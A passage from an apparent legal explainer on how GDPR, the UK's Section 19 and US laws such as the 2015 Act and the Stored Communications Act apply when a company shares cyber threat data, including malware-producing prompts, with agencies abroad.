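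US protections do not apply abroad, so a customer in Lyon can sue in a French court under the GDPR even if the 2015 Act protects the sharing in the United States. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, so an Irish subsidiary that emails a customer's details to CISA needs a lawful basis for both the sharing and the transfer.

US law is sometimes the strictest. If a US developer sent the NCSC the prompts that produced the malware, Section 19 would protect the developer from a claim for breach of confidence in the UK. But the 2015 Act does not cover sharing with foreign governments, so the Stored Communications Act might still forbid the disclosure. The developer could instead send the prompts that qualify as indicators to CISA, which can pass them to its foreign partners.
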